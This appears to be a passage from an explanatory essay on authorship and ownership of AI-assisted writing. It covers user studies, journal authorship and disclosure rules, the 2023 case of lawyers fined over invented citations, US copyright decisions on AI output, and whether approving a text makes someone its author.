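The two systems personalised different things. Zhang and colleagues had a model summarise each writing sample as five features, such as tone and sentence structure, and told the AI to follow them. The suggestions for cover letters were closer to how the person wrote when the AI had a sample, and often used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise" when it didn't. In the other experiment, the AI received a journalist's sentences that the person had highlighted. These showed which evidence the person had picked out, but not how the person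 writes or what they think of the evidence. Participants didn't rate the personalised suggestions as significantly closer to their own ideas.

Highlighting for the AI also changed how people read. Participants whose highlights fed the AI marked 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. Someone who marks nearly half of an article is no longer picking out the important parts. Qin and colleagues argue that these participants were supplying material to the AI, which couldn't use anything they left unmarked. They spent about three minutes longer reading but made only a third as many edits to their essays.

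The amount of AI text matters too. Based on multiplying the averages, people in the group with personalised suggestions wrote or edited only about 30 words per essay themselves, compared with about 150 in the other group. Having contributed so little of the text, they might have felt little ownership even if the AI had chosen its evidence well. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment still wrote about two thirds of the text themselves. Personalisation increased the AI's share in both experiments, so that increase alone can't explain why ownership rose in one and fell in the other.

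Supplying a writing sample may alone also have raised participants' sense of ownership in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however good the imitation was. Draxler and colleagues' first postcard experiment gives some idea of how much real style matching adds. All 30 participants supplied samples and believed that the AI had learned from them, but it had done so for only half. The trained model's postcards were measurably closer to the participants' own writing, yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much ownership they felt. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

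### Choosing each sentence

Who writes first may matter mainly because it affects what the writer gets to decide afterwards. *PeerPen*, a paper on a tool for replying to people in online mental health communities, concludes from a few of its 15 interviews that the order of contributions matters more than their proportion. One participant who preferred to write first estimated that the AI contributed about half the effort.

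But the tool also gave people who wrote first more control. It suggested one replacement or addition at a time, next to the writer's own words, and the writer could accept or refuse each one. Joshi and Vogel's participants with the longest prompts also wrote first, but they had no say over the sentences that came back, and they still felt much less ownership than people who wrote alone. The tasks were very different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that writing first helps when the writer can still accept or refuse each change.

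Good tools don't solve the problem for everyone. One *PeerPen* participant thought an AI-assisted reply could never be genuine and said it would feel like cheating. To this participant, a reply to someone in distress should show that another human had taken the trouble to write it.

### Who answers for the text

People who sign a text are usually held responsible for it, whether or not they feel responsible. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, while the other had only signed the brief without checking the cases. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some people who used AI drafts were less willing to take responsibility for problems in the text, but a court or an employer is unlikely to accept that as an excuse.

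Scientific journals make responsibility part of the definition of an author. Under the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals follow, an author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or critically revised it, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for the work. Someone who critically revises a chatbot's draft therefore meets the writing requirement just as someone who writes the first draft does, but changing five words probably wouldn't count as critical revision.

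A chatbot can't accept responsibility, so it can't meet these criteria. In 2023 the committee said explicitly that chatbots should not be listed as authors, and asked researchers to disclose how they had used AI to the editors and in the paper. *Nature* also ruled out AI authors and asked researchers to report AI use in the methods section. Its publisher later made an exception for AI copy editing, meaning improvements to the grammar and readability of human-written text.

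Under a rule like that, a human-primary paper may need no declaration, while an AI-primary one does. The rule is harder to apply when a chatbot goes beyond copy editing and the writer doesn't notice. If Ana asks for better grammar and the chatbot also adds a new reason to her paragraph, she may honestly believe the exception covers her.

These rules separate credit from disclosure, which the postcard experiments combined in a single box. A researcher can be the only author of a paper and still have to disclose that an AI drafted parts of it. That may suit people who think of AI as a tool and don't want to share the byline with it, but agree that readers should know it was used.

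Outside journals, disclosure can have drawbacks. *PeerPen* participants expected that people in distress would take a reply less seriously if they knew an AI had helped, and one thought that knowing this could make a suicidal person feel worse than getting no reply. Some also expected that once everyone knew such a tool existed, readers would doubt replies that people had written without it. The researchers call this authorship spillover. It is a prediction by a few people imagining how readers would react, but if it's right, staying silent about AI use harms people who never use AI.

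A single "AI-assisted" label wouldn't help much, since it would cover both someone who accepted one suggested phrase and someone who posted an AI draft unedited. *PeerPen* proposes separate labels for generated, revised and lightly assisted replies, with each community deciding what to show. Readers would still have to trust writers to choose the right label, unless the tool kept a record of every change.

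### What US copyright protects in Ana's two essays

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. According to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that AI output qualifies for protection only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A person can meet this standard when their own work is still perceptible in the output, or when they creatively arrange or modify the output. The Office decides which works to register, and courts can disagree with it.

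The US Copyright Office says in its report that prompts alone don't make the user an author because, with current technology, they "do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). Its example was an AI image of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, its pose and a human hand that didn't belong there. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes a difference.

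The same reasoning applies to text. When Ana asks for 200 words on closing streets to cars, and then for a different second reason, the chatbot determines nearly all the wording both times. A long prompt may make the essay feel more like hers, as it did for Joshi and Vogel's participants, but it gives her copyright only in any of her own wording that remains in the essay.

In the human-primary essay, Ana has copyright in her draft as soon as she writes it. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that using AI to assist doesn't take that protection away. If the chatbot fixes her grammar, she can claim copyright in nearly the whole essay. If it replaces every sentence, she still has the rights in her draft, but perhaps few in the version she submits. The table applies the Copyright Office's approach to the steps she might take.

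| What Ana does | What she can probably claim |
|---|---|
| Prompts the chatbot and asks for changes | nothing in the sentences it writes |
| Changes "streets" to "roads" in its draft | nothing more, because the edit is too small |
| Adds her own sentences about the street market | those sentences |
| Selects and orders passages from several AI drafts | the selection and order, if they are creative enough |
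| Has her own draft polished | the wording that is still recognisably hers |

Another campaigner could therefore copy the paragraph about cafés from Ana's AI-primary essay, but not her sentences about the market. The Office applied this approach to a whole book in 2024, when it registered the selection and arrangement of the AI's text in a work Elisa Shupe had made with ChatGPT, but not the individual sentences. Since 2023, the Office has also required applicants to identify AI-generated parts that are more than trivial, so a writer who wants to register a text can't always keep the chatbot's role private.

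Copyright is a poor match for the credit writers give themselves. In Gero and colleagues' experiment, people who gave the AI an outline credited the AI with only about a quarter of the ideas. But copyright doesn't protect the ideas in an outline, and if about nine tenths of the AI's draft remained in the final text, these writers could claim little of the wording. The share of five-word sequences that come from the writer is therefore more relevant to copyright than any measure of meaning.

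US courts have ruled that an author must be human, but they haven't yet decided how much that person has to contribute. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Jason Allen's case is closer to the question of how much a human must contribute. He said he had used at least 624 prompts to make a prizewinning picture, and he sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register it without a disclaimer for the AI's part.

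In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view of prompting. It ruled that a person who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion held the copyright in it, and that a blogger had infringed it. The court reasoned that the person had exercised personal judgement in choosing prompts and settings and adjusting them after seeing the first results. If a court applied this reasoning to text, Ana's requests for a different second reason might count in her favour. But this was a single lower-court ruling about a picture, and other Chinese courts don't have to follow it.

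### Whether approving a text makes someone its author

People have long put their names to words that someone else wrote. When a president reads out a promise written by a speechwriter, the president is the one expected to keep it. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the author, who chooses the words, from the principal, whose position they express. On this view, Ana can be the principal of an essay she didn't write, as long as she reads it, agrees with it and stands by it. Some of Draxler and colleagues' participants similarly argued that it was fine not to mention the AI if the sender had reviewed the text.

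The argument works well for texts that mainly commit someone to something, such as a contract, an official notice or a company's apology, but less well when readers use a text to learn about the person who signed it. A teacher reads a student's essay partly to find out whether the student can build an argument, and approving a good essay takes much less skill than writing one. The *PeerPen* participants made a similar point about care. Someone in distress wants to know that another person thought about them, and a reply that took a few seconds to approve is weak evidence of that.

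Even human ghostwriting isn't acceptable everywhere. Medical journals adopted strict authorship rules partly because companies had paid for articles that appeared under the names of independent researchers. Those researchers had approved the text, but readers would have judged it differently if they had known who wrote it.

Approval also has to involve some judgement. Most writers in the study of political paragraphs didn't want to seem more extreme, yet they accepted AI versions that made them seem so to readers. They had approved the text but not all of its effects. Ana can check her own approval by asking whether she would have rejected an equally fluent essay against closing the streets. If she would have submitted that one too, the position in the essay is hardly hers, although she is still answerable for it.

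A good ghostwriter reduces this risk by finding out what the client thinks before writing anything. If the chatbot first asked Ana what she thought, she could compare the draft with her answers and would have a much better claim that the essay expresses her views.
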